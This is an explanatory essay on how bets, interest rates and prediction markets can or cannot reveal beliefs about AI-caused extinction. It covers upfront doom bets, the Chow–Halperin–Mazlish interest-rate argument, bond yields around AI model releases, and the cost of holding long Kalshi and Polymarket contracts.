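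Colbourn's terms puzzled readers of Grilo's post. Zach Stein-Perlman commented that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing €10,000 elsewhere, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate might rise and the lending platform might fail. At 10%, a debt of €10,000 would grow to about €14,200 by January 2028, so the bet costs him at least €5,800 more if the world survives. (The real gap is wider, because the €20,000 also rises with inflation.)

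He said he bet mainly to show how serious he was, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger altogether. Another commenter thought that presenting a bet as a statement of belief is slightly harmful when the bettor expects to lose money and hopes the publicity will make up for it, because observers then learn less from bets in general.

### Can she repay?

A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* objected that Bob would refuse to lend to Alice, who expects the world to end, because he knows she will have spent all her money by the date she predicted. Another replied that Alice could still work to pay off the debt, though she might declare bankruptcy instead.

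Grilo calculated how much of this risk he could accept. He keeps his savings in a fund that tracks global shares, which historically returned about 5% a year above inflation, so €10,000 would become about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet. The bet pays €20,000, so it beats the fund if he can expect to receive more than 60% of what Colbourn owes. He expected to receive about 90%. This calculation is the break-even formula with r = 5% and a 40% chance of default in place of the chance of doom, and it doesn't use his one-in-ten-million estimate of extinction risk.

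Borrowers who are more afraid of doom may be more likely to default. Someone who still expects doom when the debt falls due might reason that the money would do more good in a last effort to prevent it. One commenter told Colbourn he was wary of such bets because defaulting would then be the rational choice. Colbourn answered that he valued his reputation more than the sums involved, and that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain had made AI so dangerous.

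For larger stakes, lenders want more security than the borrower's reputation. Colbourn has offered to bet up to $250,000 and several people were interested, but he found it hard to guarantee that he would pay. He could pledge a house, but he had been told that a court would probably not enforce the contract. A third party that both sides trusted could hold the money in escrow. A self-executing contract in cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices fell. The template that bruce published was meant to make bets easier to enforce by recasting them as gifts with a conditional promise attached, though bruce cautions that it does not guarantee a court would enforce them.

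### Can she enjoy the money?

Guaranteeing repayment creates a second problem, which critics of upfront bets consider fatal. Suppose a bettor on Yudkowsky's terms sets the repayment aside on the first day. At 2% interest she needs $155 now to have $200 in 2030. She has received only $100, so the bet leaves her with $55 less to spend today. If the world survives, she hands over the savings, and if it ends, nobody can use them, so she is worse off either way. A commenter made the same point to Colbourn, arguing that he would do better to give PauseAI the money himself than to lock up twice as much so that someone else would give it.

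A person who expects doom can benefit from being paid first if she can spend the money now and repay it out of later earnings. One proposal is to settle the bet on the agreed date and give the loser another year to pay, so that she need not start saving until she knows she has lost. Critics answered that this amounts to postponing the date of the bet by a year. They are nearly right, since either way she has to save during the year before the payment, when she may still fear doom. The proposal does show how her savings limit the size of the bet. If she earns $50,000 a year and can save a fifth of it, she can repay $10,000 after the extra year, so she can accept $5,000 at the start if she must repay double. She can accept less if she thinks AI might have taken her job by then.

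Jones's readers noticed that a house is better security than cash because its owner can live in it while it secures the debt. But a bank will also lend against a house, usually at much less than 21% a year, and an owner who can get that loan doesn't need the bet.

The money may bring her little benefit even if she is free to spend it, because if doom is three years away, she has only three years to enjoy it. Suppose the logarithmic rule holds and she normally spends $50,000 a year. She accepts $100,000 and promises to repay $200,000. Spread over three years, the money raises her spending to $83,333 a year. If the world survives, she repays the debt over the next ten years and lives on $30,000 a year. Ignoring interest and impatience, the bet is worthwhile only if she puts the chance of doom above 70%. For a bet of a few dollars on the same terms, anything above 50% would be enough.

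Caplan wrote in his second post that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. His argument works against people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who would borrow at up to 2% if she were sure of survival should accept up to about 22% on a thirteen-year loan if she puts the chance of doom at 90%. If she puts it at 20%, she should accept at most 3.8%. She might then reasonably choose a longer mortgage or delay paying off a student loan, and nobody would notice.

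Colbourn planned to give the money to PauseAI. He thought a euro donated in 2024 would do far more good than two euros in 2028, because it might help prevent the disaster. This makes his bet more sensible but harder to interpret. If he values early money at more than twice late money, he should accept Grilo's terms even if he thinks there is no chance of doom before 2028. He put that chance at about 50%, but this figure comes from his own statement and can't be inferred from the bet.

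### What an outsider can learn from these bets

Bystanders can reasonably conclude that a person who accepts a 21% rate when she could borrow at 10% is sincere, values the publicity, or both. The smaller the stake, the less they can conclude. One commenter on Caplan's post mocked the idea of signalling sincere beliefs about the most important matters by betting sums that are trivial next to the bettor's income. Colbourn's €20,000 is harder to dismiss, although he also expected his investments to more than double by 2028 if the world survived.

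Trading such bets on an exchange would not produce a probability of doom. Lenders would compete to earn 21%, whatever they believed about AI, and would push the rate down until it matched that of other loans with the same risk of default. Stein-Perlman put it briefly when he said that the market for Colbourn's bet was the market for four-year personal loans. (Interest rates across a whole economy are a separate matter, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that extinction risk should raise them.)

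An outsider can learn more about a believer's confidence if the believer has nothing to repay and the predicted date is close. In *The economics of faith* (2016), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered prizes payable before and after 21 May 2011 to members of a religious group who expected the world to end that day. Suppose a member prefers $5 now to $100 in a month, after the predicted date. Ordinary impatience can't explain that choice, so unless she doubts that the researchers will pay, she must put the chance of doom at about 95% or more. The same method fails for a date thirteen years away. A person who prefers $100 in 2017 to $200 in 2030 may expect the world to end, or she may have credit card debt at more than 5.5% interest.

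## What interest rates can and cannot say about AI and extinction

The rate on one upfront bet reveals little about the borrower's fear of doom, because she would take a bank loan if it were cheaper. But what banks charge depends on how much everybody wants to save. If millions of people expected extinction or sudden riches, many would stop saving, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to get loans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that both beliefs should therefore raise interest rates across the whole economy. Rates would rise while people were still alive to profit from the change.

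The paper grew out of a forum post in which Chow and colleagues concluded, from prices at the end of 2022, that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years. They count AI as transformative if it either raises economic growth to 30% a year or kills everyone.

### Why doom and riches should both raise rates

Economists often explain real (after-inflation) interest rates with a formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, it reads:

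r = ρ + θg + δ

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, stated as the extra yearly return people want for waiting.
- g is the yearly growth of spending per person.
- θ (theta) measures how fast the marginal utility of money falls as people get richer. Under the logarithmic rule θ is 1.
- δ (delta) is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and θ at 1. The table works the rule for three cases.

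| Case | ρ | θg | δ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth of 2% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Normal growth and a 3% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Growth of 30% | 1% | 30% | 0% | 31% |

The rule follows from the formula for the price of a dollar in a particular outcome. In the second case, someone who buys a bond that pays $1 next year, adjusted for inflation, has a 97% chance of being alive to collect. The dollar will also be worth 1/1.02 as much to her because she will be richer. She would pay at most 1/1.01 × 0.97 × 1/1.02, or 94.2 cents, for a return of 6.2%. Without the risk of extinction, she would pay at most 97.1 cents, for a return of 3%.

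When a trader compared this kind of bond with a "no" bet on extinction, her fear of extinction cancelled out because both paid only survivors. When she chooses between the bond and spending the money today, her fear lowers the price she will pay for the bond, because she can enjoy today's spending whatever happens next year.

The size of the growth effect is uncertain because economists' estimates of θ usually range from 0.5 to 5. Across that range, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of between 16% and 151%. A 3% yearly extinction risk adds about three points whatever the value of θ.

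### Evidence from 89 countries

Most studies of real rates subtract expected inflation, which is hard to estimate well, from the yield on an ordinary bond. Chow and colleagues mainly used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. They plotted these yields for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together.

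Chow and colleagues also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years, covering 89 countries. Where forecasters expected growth to be one point higher, the yield on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample with more emerging economies, they estimated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, and the difference was only 0.19 points. When they compared changes in forecasts with changes in rates, the estimates ran from about 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. No country in the sample has grown at anything like 30%, but if the 0.53 average held for a jump from 2% to 30% growth, real rates would rise by about 15 points. At 0.2, they would rise by almost 6.

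Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates, and Chow and colleagues accept that many other things must also move them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites several recent studies that found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues criticise some of the same studies for estimating expected inflation from past inflation.

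Nobody has measured how real rates respond to the risk of extinction, so the evidence for δ comes from people who learned that they were likely to live longer or shorter lives. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases show that people plan around their own deaths, but a few savers cannot move a whole economy's interest rate.

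The evidence on whether shared danger reduces saving is muddled. According to the forum post, Americans who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. The paper reports the opposite for the American surveys, and finds lower saving only in a comparison of 19 rich countries.

### What the rates of 2022 implied about timing

Chow and colleagues built a simple model to turn AI forecasts into a predicted interest rate. They simplified the timeline of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, to a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. In the model, the economy grows at 1.8% until transformative AI arrives. The AI then has a 15% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise raises growth to 30%.

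In this model the 30-year real rate would be 5.9%, against 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 added 6.5 points to the modeled rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. No real rate in their data had ever gone above 5%. They therefore concluded that either transformative AI was not coming soon or investors were badly wrong.

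Interest rates are far less useful for detecting moderate probabilities. In the same model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 added only half a percentage point to rates. The 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A steady extinction risk of 0.5% a year would also add half a point. That risk amounts to a 14% chance that everyone dies within thirty years, but nobody could distinguish its effect on rates from the bond market's ordinary movements.

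### Betting on higher rates

A forecaster who thinks investors are wrong could bet that real rates will rise. Old bonds lose value when rates rise because new ones pay more, so she could short long-term government bonds or buy a fund that does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written about making this kind of bet.

As a rule of thumb, a one-point rise in rates cuts a bond's price by a percentage equal to its duration, which is roughly the average number of years until it pays. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by three points. (The rule exaggerates large falls. A bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose about 44% if its rate rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.)

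Chow and colleagues estimate that $1 trillion is at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds with an average duration of four years, so a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss comes from bonds with over ten years to run, and rounding down gives $1 trillion. This is the total loss to everyone who owns the bonds. Traders could collect only a fraction of it, because they could not sell short anywhere near all of the bonds, and their own selling would push rates up.

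Unlike an extinction contract, this trade can pay years before the end, once other investors come to share the forecaster's view, provided she can keep the position open if rates fall first. If she expects extinction in 2045 and thinks everyone else will stay calm until the last week, she has no reason to sell bonds now. Few investors hold a 30-year bond to maturity, so most care about what the next buyer will pay and not about the 2050s.

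Chow and colleagues reply that investors are good at uncovering hidden facts. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, share prices suggested that investors had identified the firm responsible before any official finding. But those investors were guessing about something that had already happened. The best evidence that bond investors anticipate distant events is the link between 20-year rates and later growth. Chow and colleagues list tests of long-range forecasting as future work.

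They also argue that an investor who refuses the trade must believe both that AI will take over very suddenly and that markets will not price in the takeover until it happens. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects a slow disaster, but Yudkowsky and others who expect a sudden one can readily accept both beliefs.

Such a person could still borrow and spend, which doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. But, as with the loans between individuals, she would need to find someone willing to lend to her at a low interest rate.

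### Good AI, fatal AI and disasters with survivors

If real interest rates jumped to 6%, a forecaster would not know whether investors expected AI to bring great prosperity or extinction. In Chow and colleagues' model, increasing the probability that transformative AI is fatal from 0% to 100% raises the real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Andrews and Farboodi show that it is impossible to tell from any price whether investors expect "doom", meaning human extinction, or "bliss", an economy so rich that nothing is scarce. An extra dollar is worth nothing in either case, so every stock and bond has the same price today whichever outcome investors expect. Comparing risky assets with safe ones might help to distinguish ordinary fast growth from sudden doom or bliss, but could not show which of those two investors expect.

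This matters less to Chow and colleagues, who want to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. A high rate is informative whether it reflects expected growth or expected extinction, and a low rate is evidence against both.

The second half of that reply needs care, because fear of a survivable AI disaster or a social collapse would make people save more, which would lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that economists expect such disasters to lower real rates. In their paper, uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate, because people give more weight to outcomes in which they are poor.

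Fear of extinction and fear of a slump can cancel out in interest rates. In the table's normal case the rate is 3%, and adding a 3% yearly risk of extinction raises it to about 6%. Suppose that in the years humanity survives, there is also a 3% chance of a slump that halves everyone's spending. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to people in the slump, which brings the rate back down to 3%. An outsider who saw only that rate could not tell this world from one with no AI risk.

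### Would people who expect doom really spend more?

Ordinary savers may not behave as the Ramsey rule requires. Someone who fears extinction may still save, because she will need the money if she lives and planning can help her only in that case. Caplan's remark that he has never met a doomer who borrowed massively is consistent with this.

Under the rule, a person who sees a 3% annual chance of extinction can keep saving, but she should want a return three points higher before she saves as much as she did. People may not adjust even that much. Many pension contributions go out automatically every month, and a fund manager who privately fears extinction keeps buying bonds as long as her clients send money.

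Chow and colleagues answer that households can be completely short-sighted as long as financial markets look ahead, and they cite a model in which forward-looking markets are enough. But the model assumes that professional investors act on what they foresee. Investors who foresee extinction also have to choose between spending more now and betting that others will soon be afraid, so Chow and colleagues partly assume what the doubters question.

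### Better goods and the race for wealth

In January 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen quoted, without comment, Nicholas Decker's objection to the argument that growth raises interest rates, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Decker points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for instance, became both cheaper and much better. If AI leads to goods that are far better than today's, a dollar might buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. For example, someone who expects a treatment in 2040 that adds twenty healthy years to her life has a strong reason to save for it. People would therefore save more, and interest rates could fall as advanced AI approached.

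Chow and colleagues discuss a version of this argument. New goods could keep the marginal utility of money high however rich people become, in which case the prospect of good AI would leave rates unchanged but the prospect of fatal AI would still raise them. They reach the same result for people who care only about how much they spend relative to others. So if Decker is right, low rates are not evidence against a coming boom, though they are still evidence against widespread fear of imminent extinction. Even that evidence is weaker if many investors are saving for the boom, since their saving could offset the effect of other people's fear on rates.

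Competition for wealth could push rates the other way. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI replaces all human workers when it arrives, and each household then controls a share of the AI labour in proportion to its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to own capital, although none gets ahead because all save equally. A household that lent its money out instead would fall behind the others, so lenders demand a high interest rate.

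The one-year interest rate in this model is about 10% with Cotra's timeline and about 16% with one from Metaculus. If wealth had no effect on who controls the AI, it would be 3% in both cases. Thirty-year rates rise to a little over 12%, compared with 7.2% and 5.7% without that effect. Households in the model start by saving around 80% of economic output, which Maresca admits is extreme. His model also leaves out extinction, so it shows another way rates could be high without anyone fearing it.

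Maresca later found the opposite effect with a different model. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the model includes several kinds of households, and AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. He advises caution in reading long-term bond yields as a sign of what investors expect from AI.

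### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates move around AI news, rather than whether rates are high or low. They collected the dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek released major models in 2023 and 2024. For the 15 releases with enough data on either side, they tracked US bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 days after, and took the median change. They then repeated this 5,000 times with random dates to see how often chance would produce a change as large.

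For most of the government bonds studied, yields fell by a median of more than 0.1 points and stayed lower for at least three weeks. Random dates matched the change in 30-year yields only 3.8% of the time, for both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. For ordinary ten-year bonds the figure was 15%, too high to rule out chance.

Andrews and Farboodi expected that if investors were learning about AI, yields would move more than usual around a release, but not always in the same direction. Instead, the moves were of normal size and unusually often downward. The effect was stronger in 2023 than in 2024. The pattern mostly held when they checked for other explanations, such as economic announcements on nearby dates, but with so few releases it could still come from something unrelated to AI.

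If AI did cause the fall, the two main explanations under the Ramsey rule are that investors lowered their growth forecasts or that they came to see doom and bliss as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the second would require the yearly chance of doom or bliss to drop by about 0.2 points per release, or 3.12 points over all 15, though they warn that this total is unreliable because some of the periods overlap. The total is also hard to believe because the yearly chance would have had to start at 3.12% or more, which implies at least a 61% chance of doom or bliss within thirty years. The 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 was too low for that unless something else was holding it far down.

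Disappointment with AI doesn't fit well either. Around the same releases, forecasters on Metaculus began to expect a weak form of general AI sooner, although their forecasts for a more demanding version did not clearly change.

The asset manager PIMCO found a similar pattern with more releases. Its *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* covers 43 release days since January 2023 and tracks the real interest rate that investors expect for the five years starting five years ahead. That rate rose by about one percentage point over the whole period, but its changes on release days alone add up to a fall of about one point.

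PIMCO suggests that workers who fear for their jobs save more, and that investors expect AI to raise tax revenue, which would make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign that greater uncertainty about growth explained their results. But their model assumes people can fully insure each other against misfortune, so it cannot account for a worker's fear of losing her job while the economy does well.

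### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since the forum post. The 30-year rate was 2.75% when Beckworth (2026) interviewed Halperin on 31 March in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms, and far below what he would expect if investors believed in 30% growth. He added that 5% growth, though astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

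By mid-August the real rate was above 3%, according to a Chinese-language report, 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). Expected inflation had stayed at around 2.4%. The ordinary 30-year yield reached 5.69% at the start of October and was back down to 5.43% on 15 October. If expected inflation was still around 2.4%, the real rate in mid-October was about 3%.

Analysts disagree about the cause, and none of their explanations involves fear of extinction. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Borrowing on that scale raises rates even if lenders expect AI to be only a modest success, because the companies have to attract lenders. Horwich (2026), in the Federal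 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, agrees that building data centres pushes rates up, but finds that weaker housing investment has offset this for now.

Others attribute rising yields to optimism about growth. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist's view that investors may expect an AI productivity boom. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks traders have become more confident that decades of weak growth are over. Both explanations follow the Ramsey rule, but with expected growth a little higher than before and nowhere near 30%.

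A third group blames inflation and politics. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) cites geopolitical turmoil and the risk of supply shocks, and Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, cites fear of inflation after strong economic data. Yet Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ten-year yields since February was mostly in real rates. Inflation could still have contributed, since investors who expect the central bank to fight it will also expect higher real rates.

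Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They regard inflation and government deficits as the main causes.

Two weeks later, yields fell after what Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, calls an AI scare, even though two new inflation reports should have raised them. Fear of extinction should have raised real rates, so investors who bought bonds that day were more likely worried about the economy and expecting to live long enough to be repaid.

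The 30-year real rate is now about 1.4 points higher than at the end of 2022. If fear of extinction had caused the whole rise, it would imply a yearly risk of 1.4%, or about 34% over thirty years. Nobody in the bond market seems to think the risk is that high. But a 20-year inflation-linked bond would have lost about a quarter of its price, before interest and other costs, so someone who took Chow and colleagues' advice to bet on rising rates could have made money without being right about AI.

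## What it costs to hold a prediction market contract for years

Most long prediction market contracts pay no interest, although both sides hand over their full stakes when they trade and the exchange holds the money until the contract settles. Traders therefore give up the interest they could have earned on a government bond. The lost interest is trivial on a bet about next week's inflation figure, but it can exceed the profit a well-informed trader hopes to make on a bet about what AI will have done by 2030.

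### The price below which nobody sells

A trader who is certain that no AI disaster will happen within four years would still earn more from a bond paying 4% a year than from selling a "yes" contract on such a disaster at 10 cents. To sell the contract, he puts up the other 90 cents, and if he is right he collects a dollar four years later. The same 90 cents in the bond would grow to $1.05.

He breaks even if his stake is the sum that grows to a dollar in four years, which is $1 ÷ 1.04⁴, or 85.5 cents. The buyer then pays the other 14.5 cents. Nobody who can earn 4% elsewhere gains by selling for less, even if the event is impossible. For a seller who puts the chance of the event at q, with interest rate i and T years to wait, the rule is

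lowest selling price = 1 − (1 − q) ÷ (1 + i)^T

The buyer has to wait too, so she will pay at most q ÷ (1 + i)^T. If both put the chance at 20% on a four-year contract, she will pay up to 17.1 cents and the seller will want at least 31.6 cents. They can trade only if her probability exceeds his by at least (1 + i)^T − 1, which here is 17 percentage points. A buyer who puts the chance at 20% therefore needs a seller who puts it at 3% or less.

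| Years to settlement | Lowest price if the event is impossible | Difference in beliefs needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents | 4 points |
| 4 | 14.5 cents | 17 points |
| 10 | 32.4 cents | 48 points |

Buying shorter contracts doesn't avoid this cost. Four one-year contracts bought in succession at 3.8 cents each cost 14.5 cents in today's money, the same as the four-year contract.

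Sellers won't accept less than the floor price, and buyers may not be willing to pay that much. In that case the contract hardly trades, and the displayed price may reflect only a few old bets.

### What Kalshi and Polymarket pay

An exchange can remove the floor by paying interest on the money it holds. If it matches the bond, the seller loses nothing by waiting and will sell an impossible event for a fraction of a cent. (An extinction contract would fall to zero too, however likely extinction was.)

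Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, valuing each position nightly at its last traded price. With bonds at 4%, this cuts the four-year floor from 14.5 cents to 1.9 cents, and the difference in beliefs needed for a trade from 17 percentage points to 2. Only US users with an average balance of at least $250 qualify. The rate can change at any time, so a seller cannot count on these figures holding until 2030. Kalshi paid 4.05% when it introduced the scheme, and Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a trader's blog post, quotes 3.25%.

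In March 2026, Polymarket offered 4% a year from its own treasury on positions in only thirteen events, all of them political and none about AI. They included the 2028 presidential election, control of Congress, and whether Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027.

Quantcha compares one of those thirteen contracts, on JD Vance winning the 2028 election, with one that earned nothing, on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl. Moving the Vance price by a tenth of a point took about $600,000, while $30,000 would have bought every "no" on offer for the Seahawks. The Seahawks stood at 10.5% on Polymarket and 8.5% on Kalshi. If Kalshi's price was right, a seller on Polymarket would expect to gain 2 cents per contract but give up 2.9 cents in interest over the nine months, at Quantcha's rate of about 4.4%, so Polymarket's price could stay too high.

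The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interest, because a presidential election attracts far more attention than one football team and Kalshi is mainly a sports betting site. These differences don't affect the arithmetic for the Seahawks.

Kalshi has asked to let large traders post less than full collateral, which would also lower the price floor. A seller who had to post only a fifth of his stake would break even at 3.3 cents on a four-year contract for an impossible event. But collateral guarantees that winners get paid, and after an AI disaster some sellers might have nothing else to pay with.

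### The contract on the return of Jesus

The cost of waiting is easiest to see in a contract whose outcome hardly anyone doubts. In March 2025 Polymarket opened one on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, traders bet over $100,000 in three days and the price settled at 3 cents. Someone could have made $13,000 by betting against it, but would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year. At 4% interest, betting against a nine-month contract priced below 2.9 cents earns less than the interest on the same money, so interest alone could account for almost the whole price.

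Later prices fit less well. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* puts the 2025 contract at around 3% at the end of the year, when the floor had almost disappeared. The news site InGame (2026) followed the successor contract, on Jesus returning before 2027, through the early weeks of 2026. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* gives its price on 12 June.

| Date | Time left | Floor at 4% interest | Price of "yes" |
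|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 9 months | 2.9 cents | 3 cents |
| End of December 2025 | Days | Under 0.1 cents | About 3 cents |
| Early February 2026 | 11 months | 3.5 cents | About 2.5 cents |
| 10 February 2026 | Under 11 months | 3.4 cents | 4.7 cents |
| 12 June 2026 | 6½ months | 2.1 cents | 2.1 cents |

Early in 2026 the price was below the floor, so some sellers were accepting less than 4% a year. That makes sense for someone who already has money on Polymarket earning nothing, since moving it in or out takes days and requires cryptocurrency.

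The price jumped to 4.7 cents after Polymarket opened a second contract on whether the first would trade above 5 cents on 17 February, and people began buying "yes" on the first to win the second. InGame reports that the side bet drew over $665,000 of trades and paid nothing, and that Polymarket promoted the rising odds on social media as news. K&L Gates' report on regulation, *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), cites researchers' warnings that political groups or large traders may buy contracts to influence what the public believes. It would take little money to do this with a thinly traded contract on AI disaster.

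The LessWrong post's best guess is that people buy "yes" at 3 cents because they expect "no" holders to need cash later in the year, when more exciting bets come along. "No" holders who want out have to sell their contracts, and if many sell at once, the price of "no" falls and the price of "yes" rises. This happened in the 2024 election. In late October, a "yes" on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day it cost 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her there wanted their money for other bets. The price rose fivefold even though her chances hadn't improved. The price of an AI disaster contract could likewise double in a busy election week without anyone changing their mind about AI.

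A commenter on the post gave another reason to buy. When a price is below 10 cents, Polymarket rewards traders for posting offers only if they post on both sides, so some people bid for a "yes" they consider worthless. One user who said he knew the largest "yes" holders thought both explanations were partly right.

Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that betting against Christ's return in 2025 paid 5.5% a year. That is about 1.5 percentage points more than a 4% bond, for a bet that was almost certain to win. The contract attracted $3.3 million in total.

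Trading volume overstates how much money stands behind these prices. By June 2026 the newer contract had a volume of $63.7 million, but its open interest, the money in bets still outstanding, was only $1.83 million. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return*, attribute much of the volume to a user who accidentally offered $70,000 in rewards for posting offers on the contract. Traders chasing the rewards generated more than $29 million of trades in a day.

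### Interest and the taste for long shots

Contracts that settle far in the future show a similar distortion in general. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, built a model in which unlikely events become overpriced, and likely ones underpriced, as the settlement date moves further away. They tested it on a large set of real trades and found that prices matched outcomes reasonably well close to settlement but were significantly biased for events further off.

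The cost of waiting can make long shots look likelier than they are, and favourites less likely, even when nobody misjudges the odds. If everybody gives an event four years away a 5% chance, buyers of a $1 contract should pay at most 4.3 cents and sellers should ask at least 18.8. At any price in between, both sides expect to earn less than a bond would pay. If they split the loss evenly, the price is 11.5 cents. For an event that everybody gives a 95% chance, the even split is 88.5 cents.

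Gamblers also overpay for long shots, even at racetracks, where bets settle too quickly for interest to matter. Interest also explains little of the heavy losses that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi's cheapest contracts, because their prices come from the last ten days before closing. At 4% a year, ten days of waiting adds about a tenth of a cent to the price floor. A buyer who loses 60% on average on a 5-cent contract has overpaid by 3 cents, nearly thirty times as much.

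Outsiders can correct for interest, since they know the rate and the deadline. They have no such formula for the taste for long shots.

One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that an exchange could remove the interest effect without paying interest by no longer requiring the prices of "yes" and "no" to add up to a dollar. If everyone put the event at 20%, a four-year "yes" could sell for 17.1 cents and a "no" for 68.4 cents. Dividing 17.1 by the total of 85.5 gives back the 20%. Others proposed that exchanges keep the stakes in Treasury bills or share funds and pay winners whatever those earned.

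### Why long contracts attract so little money

Even an exchange that paid full interest on stakes might struggle to attract traders to a ten-year contract on AI. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides the people who trade in markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", professionals who profit from better analysis. Savers want their money to grow, as it does on average in shares and bonds, but a prediction market only moves money from losers to winners and takes a fee. Interest narrows the difference but gives savers no reason to prefer a contract to a bank account.

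Gamblers want results quickly. In late March 2024 the magazine found £5,190 bet on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a match under way at a minor tournament in Naples. Options traders also favour short-term contracts. Millions of S&P 500 options were due to expire within a week, compared with fewer than 200 for the most distant date, in December 2026.

Without savers or gamblers to trade against, expert traders, known as sharps, have little to win. In the magazine's example, a contract costs 50 cents, an expert thinks it is worth 60, and $100 of buying raises the price to 60. She can expect to earn only a few dollars for her research, and she should also worry that the seller is another expert.

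That leaves hedgers, who would accept an unfavourable price because the contract pays when they need money. Works in Progress argues that hedgers care about market outcomes, such as the level of a share index, and that banks have already built better products for those. The argument applies well to an AI bust, because an investor who fears one can buy puts, which pay more the further prices fall. It applies less well to an AI-run attack on a power grid, since a factory owner might lose a month's income while share prices barely moved. But insurance would cover her actual loss, while a yes/no contract would pay the same amount whether her factory lost power for a day or a month.

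*Disagreements with Work In Progress Article "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* objects that weather and volatility derivatives have the same supposed defects as prediction markets, yet people trade them. These examples show that a market can exist without savers. But both products have natural hedgers, such as a gas supplier that earns less in a mild winter. It is harder to name a business that needs a ten-year contract on AI disaster.

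The magazine wrongly predicted that these markets would stay small. Hanania points this out in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* but thinks some of the magazine's larger points have held up. Gamblers did join, mostly for bets that settle soon. Asterisk found that sports make up about 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's.

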